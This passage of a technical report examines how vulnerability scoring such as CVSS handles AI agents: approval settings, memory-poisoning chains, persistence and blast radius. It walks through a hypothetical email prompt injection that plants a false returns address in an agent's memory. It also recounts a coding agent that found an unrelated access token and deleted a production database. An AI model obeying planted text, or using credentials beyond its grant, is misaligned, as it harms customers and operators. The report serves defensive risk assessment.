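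Developers describe similar habits in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. People who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

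*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as a request to run a setup script without showing what it would do.

Automated checks can also stop an agent's harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. An agent supervised by that classifier acts without human approval, yet it would carry out fewer dangerous commands than one whose user approves every command. A metric based only on human approval would wrongly rank the classifier-supervised agent as the riskier of the two. For security, the more useful measure is the share of harmful actions that any check, human or automated, stops before they take effect.

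### Why User Interaction does not measure autonomy

User Interaction is about whether a person must take part in the attack, while autonomy is about whether anyone can stop the result.

Suppose an employee at one shop asks the agent to deal with the day's complaints, and the agent sends every reply unreviewed. Under FIRST's wording, the employee's request arguably counts as user interaction, so User Interaction is Required and the score is 5.9. At another shop, the agent starts work by itself but holds each reply for an hour so that a supervisor can cancel it. The attack doesn't need anyone to act, so User Interaction is None and the score is higher, at 6.5, even though only this shop has a chance to stop the attack.

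Version 4.0 does not solve the problem, because its Passive and Active values for user interaction don't show whether someone could have stopped the action. *User Interaction*, a reference page from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduces the definitions for both versions. In 4.0, Passive covers limited, involuntary interaction, while Active covers specific, conscious interaction with the system and the attacker's payload. A deliberate click on "approve" would probably count as Active even if the reviewer never read the draft, and Active lowers the score more than Passive does.

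### Two scales of autonomy

There is no standard scale for how much an agent does without human approval. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes this and adapts a scale from self-driving cars. Two other proposals, each with five levels, show how much the choice of scale matters.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) defines a Degree of Autonomy for financial institutions, which rank their automated models by risk. The degree describes how closely people oversee an agent's actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role.

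| Level | Narayanan and Nagaraj | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person approves every action | Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Actions go ahead after a delay unless a person intervenes | Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work |
| 3 | A person reviews summaries of the agent's actions daily | Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice |
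| 4 | The agent refers exceptions to a person, and nobody reviews routine actions | Approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions | Observer: the user can watch the agent and shut it off |

An agent that needs human approval ranks at the bottom of one scale and near the top of the other. In configuration A, the support agent reads the mail, looks up orders and writes the reply alone, then waits for a person to accept it. This is level 1 on Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale but closest to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Configuration B has no approval step, so it is level 5 on the first scale and, if the agent never asks for help, also on the second. Removing approval therefore raises the agent four levels on the first scale but only about one on the second.

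The oversight scale is the better starting point for a security metric because its levels describe when a person could stop an action. The role scale is mainly a tool for designing products, and it may be hard to apply consistently. Wu and colleagues tried it in an early version of their survey but replaced it with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work, because pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret. Only three people took part in the pilot sessions, so this is weak evidence.

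Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add more user involvement in each round until it succeeds often enough. The result is the least involvement the agent needs. A capable support agent would get the same level in configurations A and B, because it can write and send a good reply without help in both. But the involvement relevant to security is the amount the product enforces.

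*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes inspecting the agent's code. This may be a better way to judge how much the agent does without human approval, because an enforced approval step should be visible in the code. Inspection would not show how carefully people read the approval prompts.

### The Recursive Governance score

Narayanan and Nagaraj combine the Degree of Autonomy (*A*) with an Impact score (*I*) and a tool score (*T*):

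*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the most harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause. The tool score adds up fixed weights for all the agent's tools and is capped at 20.

| Type of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads from an external service | 1.0 |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5.0 |

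The highest possible score is 38. Agents scoring 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, the riskiest group. Those scoring at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

Suppose the support agent has an Impact of 5 in both configurations. In A, it reads mail and looks up orders (0.5 each) and writes drafts (2.5), for a tool score of 3.5. In B, it sends irreversible replies (5.0) instead of writing drafts, so the tool score is 6.

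- Configuration A: 0.6 × (5 × 1) + 0.4 × 3.5 = 4.4, in Tier 3
- Configuration B: 0.6 × (5 × 5) + 0.4 × 6 = 17.4, in Tier 2

This separates the two configurations more clearly than CVSS does. But if the agent in B refers unusual cases to a manager, an analyst might choose level 4 for autonomy. The score would then fall to 14.4 and the agent would drop to Tier 3, even though nobody checks the routine replies that leak addresses.

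The formula also counts approval twice. Narayanan and Nagaraj give an Impact of 5 to an example agent whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker, and a 10 to one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. Removing the person can therefore raise both Impact and autonomy, which the formula then multiplies. The tool score does not depend on approval, so a tool for wire transfers adds 2 points to the result whether a person approves every transfer or none. Multiplying the levels also treats level 4 as four times level 1, which is open to the objection that Spring and his colleagues made to arithmetic on CVSS categories.

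The cap on the tool score prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the result. One of the paper's invented agents has 60 tools that only read internal data, which would give a tool score of 30 without the cap. With the cap, the agent scores 9.2 overall and stays in Tier 3. Narayanan and Nagaraj say they prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but this holds only if the rest of the score is low. An agent with an Impact of 6 and an autonomy level of 4 scores 14.4 before counting tools. Adding four tools that only read internal data raises its score to 15.2 and puts it in Tier 2.

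The paper's only test is a simulation of 17 invented agents, and the researchers chose each agent's impact, autonomy and tools. They made one agent fail its safety check, and the software blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or through others. The blocking rule guarantees that result and does not use the autonomy level. The simulation therefore provides no evidence that higher autonomy levels go with more harm, or that two analysts would assign the same level to an agent.

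### Whether autonomy belongs in a base score

Even if autonomy matters, it arguably does not belong in a base score, because it is a property of the deployment rather than the flaw. Base metrics should be constant across users, but two organizations can run the same flawed agent with different approval settings. Anthropic's study of agent use supports this view, describing autonomy as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment" shaped by the model, the user and the product.

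Configurable approval settings make it hard to define a base metric for autonomy. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, replacing most permission prompts with an automated classifier. If the metric followed the default setting, the scores of existing flaws could have changed that day even though the flaws had not. If it followed FIRST's rule of scoring the configuration that the attack needs, it would probably have been at its maximum all along, because users could already bypass the prompts. Most configurable agents would then get the same value, and the metric would hardly distinguish between them.

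The objection is weaker when the vendor fixes the level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability. If a product has no approval step and customers cannot add one, its autonomy is as constant as any other feature of the code, and a base metric could record it.

For configurable agents, the objection holds, so the vendor should state which levels of autonomy the product allows and which is the default, and the customer should record the level in use. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly says that an assessment of an agent's capabilities informs the level of autonomy an organization allows but does not determine it. OWASP's scoring system for agents also keeps its autonomy factor separate from the CVSS score it starts from.

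The customer would also need to know how well its approval step works. It could estimate this by occasionally placing fake harmful drafts in the reviewer's queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

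## Persistent memory and chains of context

An approval step can stop a harmful reply before it goes out, but it offers less protection when an attack leaves a note in the agent's memory and the harm comes days later, in a reply that looks routine. CVSS rates flaws one at a time. FIRST's guidance on vulnerability chaining, which covers attackers who exploit one flaw so that they can exploit another, is the closest CVSS comes to addressing such a sequence.

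### How FIRST scores a chain of flaws

To score a chain, the analyst takes the exploitability of the least restrictive flaw and the impact of the most damaging one. In FIRST's example, flaw A has three High impacts, but only someone with an account on the machine can exploit it. Flaw B lets a remote attacker without an account run code on the machine with Low impacts, but only after a user takes some action. Both flaws have Low attack complexity and leave Scope Unchanged.

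| | Attack Vector | Privileges Required | User Interaction | Each of the three impacts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | Local | Low | None | High | 7.8 |
| Flaw B | Network | None | Required | Low | 6.3 |
| B followed by A | Network | None | Required | High | 8.8 |

Flaw B lets the stranger act as a local user, which flaw A requires. The chain therefore has B's exploitability and A's impact. The analyst should list both flaws and their individual scores beside the chained score.

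"Least restrictive" has to apply here to one flaw's values as a set. Picking the easiest value for each metric separately would replace B's required user interaction with A's None and raise the chain's score to 9.8, even though the attacker cannot reach A without the user interaction that B depends on.

The method is guidance and not a formal metric. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) still has a section on it.

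### From one email to another customer's reply

In configuration C, the support agent has long-term memory. Suppose the attacker sends an email about a late parcel and hides a line in it saying that returns now go to a new depot, at an address the attacker controls.

1. The agent reads the email and treats the hidden line as a genuine instruction from the shop.
2. It writes a summary of the inquiry, which includes the new returns address.
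3. The memory software saves the summary.
4. Nine days later, another customer asks how to send back a coat. The software loads the summary into the agent's context because it mentions returns.
5. The agent gives the customer the attacker's address, and the customer mails the coat there.

This is a context chain, a sequence in which text from one source passes through summaries, memory, tools or other agents and shapes later actions. A vendor would readily call only the first step a vulnerability. Summarizing, saving, loading and answering are features the shop wanted, and they work as designed. FIRST's method combines multiple vulnerabilities, so it doesn't apply here.

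Ordinary errors in an agent's persistent memory can make an attack worse. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who puts a payment instruction, valid only through June 30, into a supplier's paperwork. The agent stores the payment details without the expiry date, and on July 13 it sends an invoice payment to the obsolete account.

Summaries can also weaken an attack. In *MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents, planted text did the most damage in memories that store records intact and less in those that summarize them. But *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which stored notes sometimes made a claim sound more certain than the user had. An analyst can't assume either effect will dominate in a particular product.

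The third step is arguably a vulnerability too, because the software let a stranger set shop policy. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to supply information from permission to set rules for future behavior. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes violations of an implicit security policy, so a numbering authority could accept the argument. The chain would then have two flaws, but combining them would add little, because the result would have the email's exploitability and the false note's impact, as it would if the analyst had scored everything as one flaw.

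### Scoring the whole chain as one flaw

An analyst can do that directly, since FIRST allows any final impact that the analyst is confident an attacker can achieve. With High attack complexity, no user interaction and Scope Unchanged, the false returns address scores 5.9 if Integrity is High and 3.7 if it is Low. (The 7.4 given earlier for configuration C also counts the leaked home address.)

This produces a usable score, but the score is the same however long the attack lasts. If the note changes 5% of replies at a shop that answers 200 customers a day, it affects about 10 customers in one day and about 300 in 30 days.

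The delay may also lower the score. In the Badlock example, FIRST set User Interaction to Required because the attacker had to wait for someone to act. An analyst who applies that reasoning to the customer with the coat would do the same, even though the customer only asked the shop a question. The score would then drop from 5.9 to 5.3.

A single score also does not show where the chain is likely to break. Chen and colleagues ran 310 attacks on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, and recorded how far each attack got.

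| Stage reached | Average share of all attacks |
|---|---|
| The memory accepts a new entry or a change | 91.1% |
| The planted meaning is in memory | 84.2% |
| The agent recalls it in a later task | 76.1% |
| The agent acts on it | 53.7% |
| The intended harm follows | 50.3% |

The largest drop comes when the agent decides whether to act on what it has recalled. A vendor could make the agent much more skeptical at that point without changing any CVSS metric, because the exploitability metrics mostly describe how an attacker gets in. The researchers designed the later tasks to give the planted text a natural chance to resurface, so the rates do not predict how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use.

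### Authority before and after an attack

In an SC Media commentary, Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing access privileges, proposes a different way to describe chains. A vulnerability record would state the authority an attacker needs to exploit the flaw (the entry state) and the authority the attacker holds afterward (the exit state). CVSS captures much of the entry state through Privileges Required but has no field for the exit state.

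Greene's example is a pair of Cisco flaws. CVE-2023-20198 gave an attacker with no login a powerful local account. CVE-2023-20273, which scored 7.2, then let that account gain root access (full control of the device), and the attacker installed an implant that persisted. Greene accepts the 7.2 but objects that defenders cannot tell from it that the flaw completed a path from the new account to root.

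Greene's employer has an interest in making privileges central to the discussion, but the idea is useful for context chains because it also applies to steps that are not vulnerabilities.

| Point in the chain | What the sender of the email can influence |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | Nothing beyond the email itself |
| After the agent obeys the hidden line | The reply to that email |
| After the software saves the summary | Replies to any later customer who asks about returns |

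The sender's authority grows most when the software saves the summary, so that step is a good place for the vendor to add a check. The exit state of an agent attack is less definite than root access because it depends on which notes the software loads and which tools the agent has. The exit state also doesn't show how long the attacker keeps the authority.

### Survival, dormancy and return

A planted note has three properties related to time. Survival is how long the note can influence the agent. Dormancy is the gap between planting the note and its first effect. Return is whether the effect comes back after a patch, a correction or a reset. In the example, the false returns address survives until someone removes it and lies dormant for nine days. It could return if the software later rebuilds its summaries from old emails.

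Despite their name, the temporal metrics in CVSS do not describe any of these, because they cover only exploit code, fixes and confidence in the report. When the vendor releases an official fix, the false note's score falls from 5.9 to 5.7, even if the note still directs parcels to the attacker.

Conventional attacks can also outlast a patch, as the Cisco implant did. But root access on a device normally means High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the score is already high. In configuration C, a flaw that might score 5.9 or even 3.7 lets an attacker with no privileges gain a lasting foothold by email.

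#### How long planted text survives

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) tested five memory systems by placing one malicious instruction in the result of a single tool call and then giving the agent ordinary tasks. Each task ran in a new session with a fresh context, so the instruction could act only through memory. The tests first used a plain instruction, then one that another model had refined to suit the memory system. Some tests began with about 50 harmless conversations already in the agent's memory.

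The table shows how often the attack affected at least one later task.

| Memory system | Plain instruction | Refined instruction | Memory already full of other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

The last column comes from sequences that mixed four kinds of work, while the other two come from sequences with only one kind each, so part of the difference may be due to the tasks.

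The systems usually stored the instruction, and four of them kept some form of the plain version in at least 97% of runs. But Graphiti retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because it searches for facts about relationships, and those facts can omit the planted text.

In mixed sequences of up to 60 sessions, run without the earlier conversations, the attack's influence faded in every system except Letta. In Letta, it affected about 15% of tasks throughout, probably because part of Letta's memory is loaded into every session. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) calls this retrieval-independent persistence, to distinguish it from planted text that resurfaces only when a request is relevant to it. The agent Hermes also loads its memory at the start of every session, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found it substantially more vulnerable than OpenClaw.

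But the attack never succeeded when Letta's memory already held other conversations. How long planted text survives therefore depends partly on what the customer's agent has already stored, and the vendor cannot know that when it writes an advisory.

#### How long it can lie dormant

Whether an AI agent retrieves a false memory appears to depend more on the subject of later requests than on the number of sessions in between. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used documents to plant false memories about a user, such as a preference for a certain brand, and tested their effect in new conversations. The memory software retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time when the new request was on a related subject, and at most 18% of the time when it was not.

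They also estimated how often the whole attack would succeed, from planting the memory to changing the assistant's behavior.

| Purpose of the false memory | Related requests | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| To change what the assistant says | 41.0% to 73.9% | 0% to 1.0% |
| To change what the agent does | 3.0% to 66.0% | 0% to 5.0% |

The ranges cover six models. Much of the spread in the second row comes from how often each model's assistant stores the false memory. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the memories meant to change its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%.

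*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) varied the delay between planting a note and its use from zero to eight sessions, and attacks on undefended agents succeeded 51% to 61% of the time. An attacker can therefore plant a false returns address and wait until someone asks about returns. A busy shop gets through eight sessions quickly, though, and the experiment with 60 sessions suggests that many planted notes fade.

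People may not notice when a dormant note takes effect. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang and colleagues removed the malicious text after the agent had stored it as a rule, then assigned a legitimate task in a new session. Among cases where the agent had kept the rule, an average of 55.7% ended with the agent making the attacker's choice and completing the task with no sign of trouble, such as looping or contradicting itself. Wang and colleagues had made the agent more likely to keep the rule by asking it to adopt a workflow convention.

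#### Whether it returns after cleanup

Correcting the agent in conversation may not stop an attack if the malicious rule stays in storage. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) defines a test for this kind of relapse. The attack succeeds if the user explicitly corrects the agent and the agent later goes back to the attacker's choice.

Deleting the original rule may not be enough either, because each time an agent acts on planted text, it may save a record of what it did, and that record can carry the instruction forward. In the A-MEM runs with the refined instruction, Yang and colleagues found at least one copy or rewrite in 63% of the later tasks that retrieved any planted text.

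Thorough deletion can erase far more than the targeted content. The *Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes LinEra, a system that tracks which memories came from which sources and deletes them together. When the agent summarized whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the derived memories. When it summarized four turns at a time, the same deletion erased only 3.8%.

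Chen and colleagues tested cleanup with a general request that did not identify the planted text. The agents removed the text in 86.3% of cases but kept all the required legitimate memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%.

The surrounding software made a large difference to cleanup. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, planted text got into memory in 86.1% of cases under both OpenClaw and Hermes. Cleanup succeeded in 93.3% of the poisoned cases under OpenClaw but only 24.0% under Hermes. A vendor that sells only the memory system could not give one persistence rating that fits both.

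### Defenses against planted memories

Instructions that tell a model to distrust outside text protect some models better than others. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, an optimized set of instructions cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs to 6.2%. When the researchers adapted the attack to the defense, the rate rose to 64.6%. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none, even under the adapted attack.

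Tracking where each memory came from looks more promising. The defense in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* ties a memory's authority to its source when the agent saves it, so a stranger's claim doesn't become shop policy when the agent summarizes it. The defense stopped every attempt to trigger a consequential action, regardless of the delay. It also blocked all 1,152 runs of four attacks published by other researchers, while the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

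However, the defense relies on software to label sources correctly, and it is not designed to stop planted text from biasing answers. It would probably prevent a false note from triggering a refund in configuration D, but the agent might still give customers the wrong returns address.

Source records also help after an attack. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a format for memory records and a test that measures recovery from 30 planted entries. Its score, Recovery-Completeness, is the harmonic mean of the share of planted text removed and the usefulness that remains, multiplied by resistance to the text coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. A set of detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, while source records were the most effective aid to recovery. But no automatic method could remove instructions embedded in legitimate memories while leaving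 those memories intact, so a person had to review them.

### Persistence in the TrustX ARC framework

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, two of which concern time.

| Dimension | 1 (Low) | 2 (Medium) | 3 (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Temporal Coupling | Isolated actions | Chained workflows with possible domino effects | Continuous autonomous feedback loops |

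An agent rated 3 on any dimension is in Tier 3, the riskiest group. If its highest rating is 2, it is in Tier 2, however low its average is.

The coding assistant in their example only suggests code as a developer types. It gets a 2 for Persistence, because it uses the open codebase as context during a session, a 2 for the sensitivity of its data, and a 1 for everything else, including Temporal Coupling. The total is 14 and the average is 1.17, which would be low enough for Tier 1, but the two ratings of 2 put it in Tier 2.

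Persistence in ARC measures whether an agent can retain information, not how well an attacker's text survives in its memory. All five systems in *MemoryDojo* provide long-term memory and would score 3, though the plain instruction affected three times as many runs with A-MEM as with Mem0. The support agent in configuration C would also score 3, even if the shop erased its memory every night.

The ratings are not always consistent. Liu and colleagues rate their example purchasing agent 2 for Persistence and place it in Tier 2, although they say such agents can use account history from earlier sessions. By their definition, that sounds like long-term memory, which would put the agent in Tier 3.

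ARC could also miss persistence in files. Attackers can hide instructions in the configuration files that coding assistants read, and those instructions last until someone removes them, even if the assistant has no memory of its own. ARC lists this attack as an additional risk factor for coding assistants, but additional factors don't affect the tier.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks rather than agents. Three of its categories cover attacks that act within one model call, within one session or across sessions, and a fourth covers threats that sit in the model's training or have no distinct payload. This approach is more suitable for scoring vulnerabilities, but a note that takes effect the next morning and one that returns after three cleanups would both count as cross-session attacks.

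### What a persistence metric should record

A persistence metric should describe the planted text, wherever the agent stores it, and record the time properties separately. The last column shows what the vendor might enter for configuration C.

| Question | Possible values | Configuration C |
|---|---|---|
| How long can planted text survive? | Until the task ends, until the session ends, or until someone removes it | Until someone removes it |
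| When can it act? | Only in the original session, later in related tasks, or in every later session | Later in related tasks |
| What ends its effect? | The patch, a documented cleanup, or no known cleanup | Unknown until tested |
| Who can plant it, and whose tasks can it affect? | The authority before and after the attack | Anyone who can send an email, and any customer |

A longer dormancy makes an attack harder to investigate, though not always more severe. A shop that keeps its email for 30 days could not trace a note that first takes effect on day 40. The customer should compare the longest possible delay with how long it keeps its records.

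The vendor can state the longest survival the product allows and document how to clean up. The customer has to add its own settings, such as how often it erases the memory. Neither should sum these values, because they are only ordered categories, like those in CVSS.

To fill in the table, the vendor could plant a harmless marker, run a fixed set of later tasks, apply the patch and the documented cleanup, and run the tasks again. It should test with both an empty and a full memory, since Letta's results changed so much between the two. It should also check that legitimate memories remain, because otherwise wiping everything would count as a perfect cleanup. The advisory could then state whether installing the patch is enough or whether customers must also search their agents' memories for text planted before the fix.

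## How far the agent's tools can spread damage

A planted note or a hidden line in an email can do only as much harm as the agent's tools allow. An agent's blast radius is the set of systems, data and people that an attacker who controls the agent can affect through its tools and permissions. CVSS has no metric for blast radius, although Scope and the three impact metrics cover parts of it.

### Why High is a ceiling

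Suppose an attacker's email makes an agent forward the finance director's mailbox, which contains plans for a merger. At another company, a similar email makes an agent copy the entire document store, including contracts, payroll and customer files. Confidentiality is High in both cases under FIRST's definition, because disclosing the merger plans is serious enough to qualify and the document store is exposed in full.

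With High attack complexity, no user interaction, Scope Unchanged and no other harm, both flaws score 5.9. A flaw that let an attacker take both the mailbox and the document store would also score 5.9, because High is the highest impact value.

### Permissions, credentials and other agents

An agent's permissions limit what a successful prompt injection can achieve. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that an agent with no way to communicate externally cannot send documents to an outsider, whatever text an attacker gets into its context. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that is allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission.

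*LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls this a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks an authorized program into misusing its authority. According to the survey, permissions that are broader or last longer than the task requires make the problem worse.

Stored credentials can let an agent cause damage well beyond the reach of the tools its owner meant to provide. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, hit a login problem during a routine task. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The company's founder had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave full control of the company's account on its hosting platform, Railway. The agent used it to delete the production database in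 nine seconds. The backups were on the same storage volume, so they were lost too.

Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent that accidentally deleted a production database. It reports that data from the previous few months could not be fully restored, although the company's founder later said the data had been recovered. An attacker in control of the agent could have deleted the database too. A list of the agent's tools would not have shown that it could do this.

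An agent that can call other agents may gain access to whatever they can reach. If the support agent could ask a warehouse agent to redirect parcels, an attacker could use that permission too. Muruaga proposes that software outside the model should limit each agent in such a chain to permissions that both its own role and the agent that called it have. Each agent also inherits a damage budget that can only shrink. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, the blast radius cannot grow from one agent to the next.

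Under this rule, an agent cannot delegate a task that it has no permission to do itself, so the first agent in the chain may need broad permissions. Those permissions make it a more valuable target.

Muruaga tested the method by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the test did not rely on a model to resist attacks. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the method, depending on the kind of work, and in none with it. However, the agents' success on legitimate tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. The method also blocks only the combinations of actions that someone has thought to prohibit.

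### A tool graph for configuration D

An analyst can find the blast radius by drawing the agent, its tools and the resources they reach as a graph. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization in AI agents, describes methods that count every resource accessible from a starting point in such a graph.

The support agent in configuration D reads and answers mail, looks up orders, keeps a memory, issues refunds and runs code. Suppose the code tool can contact any server on the internet. The machine that runs the tool also stores two passwords, one for a supplier's ordering site and one for the order database. The database password allows changes, although the lookup tool only reads. The credentials for mail, memory and payments are on a separate server the code tool cannot access.

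| Resource | How the agent reaches it | Can it write? | What cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's mailbox | Mail tool | No | Nothing |
| Other people's inboxes | Reply tool | Yes | A sent message |
| Order database | Lookup tool, or code tool with the stored password | Yes, with the password | Nothing, if a separate backup exists |
| Memory | Memory tool | Yes | Nothing, if a clean copy exists |
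| Payment account | Refund tool | Yes | A completed refund |
| Files on the agent's machine | Code tool | Yes | Nothing, if a separate backup exists |
| Supplier's ordering site | Code tool with the stored password | Yes | An order that has shipped |
| Outside servers | Code tool | Yes | An upload of customer data |

The agent can reach eight resources, write to seven of them and cause irreversible effects through four. The next table shows what happens if the shop makes one change at a time. The scores assume High attack complexity, no user interaction and Scope Unchanged.

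| Change | Reachable | Writable | Irreversible effects | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | 4 | 8.1 |
| Remove the refund tool | 7 | 6 | 3 | 8.1 |
| Remove the reply tool | 7 | 6 | 3 | 8.1 |
| Remove the lookup tool | 8 | 7 | 4 | 8.1 |
| Move both passwords off the machine | 7 | 5 | 3 | 8.1 |
| Remove the code tool | 5 | 3 | 2 | 7.4 |

Removing the lookup tool does not protect the order database, because the code tool can still open it with the stored password. Removing the reply tool does not prevent a leak either, since the code tool can upload the addresses to an outside server. Moving the passwords protects the supplier's site and makes the order database read-only without removing any tool.

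Removing the code tool is the only change that lowers the CVSS score, from 8.1 to 7.4 if fraudulent refunds make Integrity High. The other changes leave the score at 8.1 because the code tool alone makes all three impacts High.

Counting resources is crude because it treats a payment account the same as a set of notes. Muruaga's method gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1, but the organization has to choose the weights. The list of resources is more useful than the total because the shop can use it to see which connection to remove.

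### The Skill Agentic Risk Score

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) includes blast radius in a score for agent skills, such as OpenClaw's add-ons. (The lead author is not the Hossain who led the approval experiment.) A language model reads each skill and rates it from 0 to 3 on five dimensions.

| Dimension and weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Fidelity Risk (IFR), 2 | No free text affects the tool | User text feeds one fixed operation | User text can affect settings or the choice of tool | User text enters the instructions unchecked |
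| Data Gravity (DG), 1.5 | Public data | Internal but not sensitive | Personal data, credentials or financial records | Health records, private keys, payment instruments or authentication secrets |
| Action Irreversibility (AI), 1.5 | Only reads | Changes with a clear way to undo them | Changes to shared data that are only partly reversible | Permanent actions, such as deletions, payments and sent messages |
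| Blast Radius (BR), 2 | The requesting user's own resources | A limited group, such as a team | All users of a service | Outside systems or third parties, or an attack that can spread between organizations |
| Chain Amplification (CA), 2 | Other skills add no danger | Other skills add little | Other skills create an attack path, such as reading data and then leaking it | The skill greatly multiplies harm, for example by helping an attacker move between systems |

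The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) is a weighted sum, scaled so that the maximum is 10:

SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) / 2.7

Scores below 4.0 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

One of the paper's examples is a skill that deletes messages from the user's own mailbox. The researchers give it a Blast Radius of 1 and a total score of 7.2 (High). But under their rubric, Blast Radius is 0 when only the requesting user's resources are at risk. Correcting this lowers the total to 6.5 (Medium).

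For the support agent in configuration B, reasonable ratings are 3 for Instruction Fidelity Risk and Action Irreversibility and 2 for the other three dimensions, which gives a score of 8.0. In configuration D, an analyst could justify a 3 on every dimension, for a score of 10.0. Removing the refund tool would leave the score at 10.0, so SARS has a ceiling too.

The Blast Radius levels also combine the number of people affected with whether the harm crosses an organizational boundary. A skill that could harm one outside supplier gets a 3, while one that could expose every user of a large service may get only a 2.

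### How the researchers checked the score

The test set comes from *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, by an overlapping team (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026). It contains 78 confirmed malicious skills and 22 benign controls, all from ClawHub, the community site for OpenClaw. The benchmark uses the same SARS formula and nearly the same Blast Radius levels, but defines Blast Radius more narrowly, as the number of users or downstream systems that a single successful attack affects. That definition could lower the support agent's rating in configuration B, where each email exposes only one customer.

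The language model judged all 78 malicious skills Suspicious or Malicious and all 22 controls Benign. These results are evidence for the verdicts but not for the SARS values. The labels do not include how much damage each skill could do, so a skill correctly judged malicious could still have the wrong Blast Radius.

The results also depend on which model does the rating. In the benchmark, Hossain and colleagues had four models rate the same skills. The share of skills in which the models found vulnerabilities ranged from 35% to 95%, and their average Blast Radius ratings ranged from 0.47 to 1.44. The model at 95% must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 benign skills, so either benign skills often contain vulnerabilities or the model reported many false positives.

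The *SkillVetBench* paper also reports 1,299 evaluations on a public leaderboard as of May 24, 2026. These evaluations have no labels to check them against, and the model reads each skill without running it. In the paper's example of a skill that controls a Windows desktop, the model's CVSS version 4.0 ratings include High impacts on other systems, but it rates Blast Radius only 1, meaning the harm stays within a limited group.

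The researchers emphasize two types of malicious skill, data exposure and supply chain attacks (in which a skill installs unverified software). Both score low under CVSS 4.0, but the model still classified them as Suspicious. The table gives the average ratings for all seven types, with SARS calculated from the published averages.

| Type of malicious skill | Number | Average Blast Radius | Average CVSS 4.0 score | Average SARS |
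|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 9 | 2.00 | 4.54 | 6.6 |
| Command injection | 27 | 1.41 | 4.16 | 6.3 |
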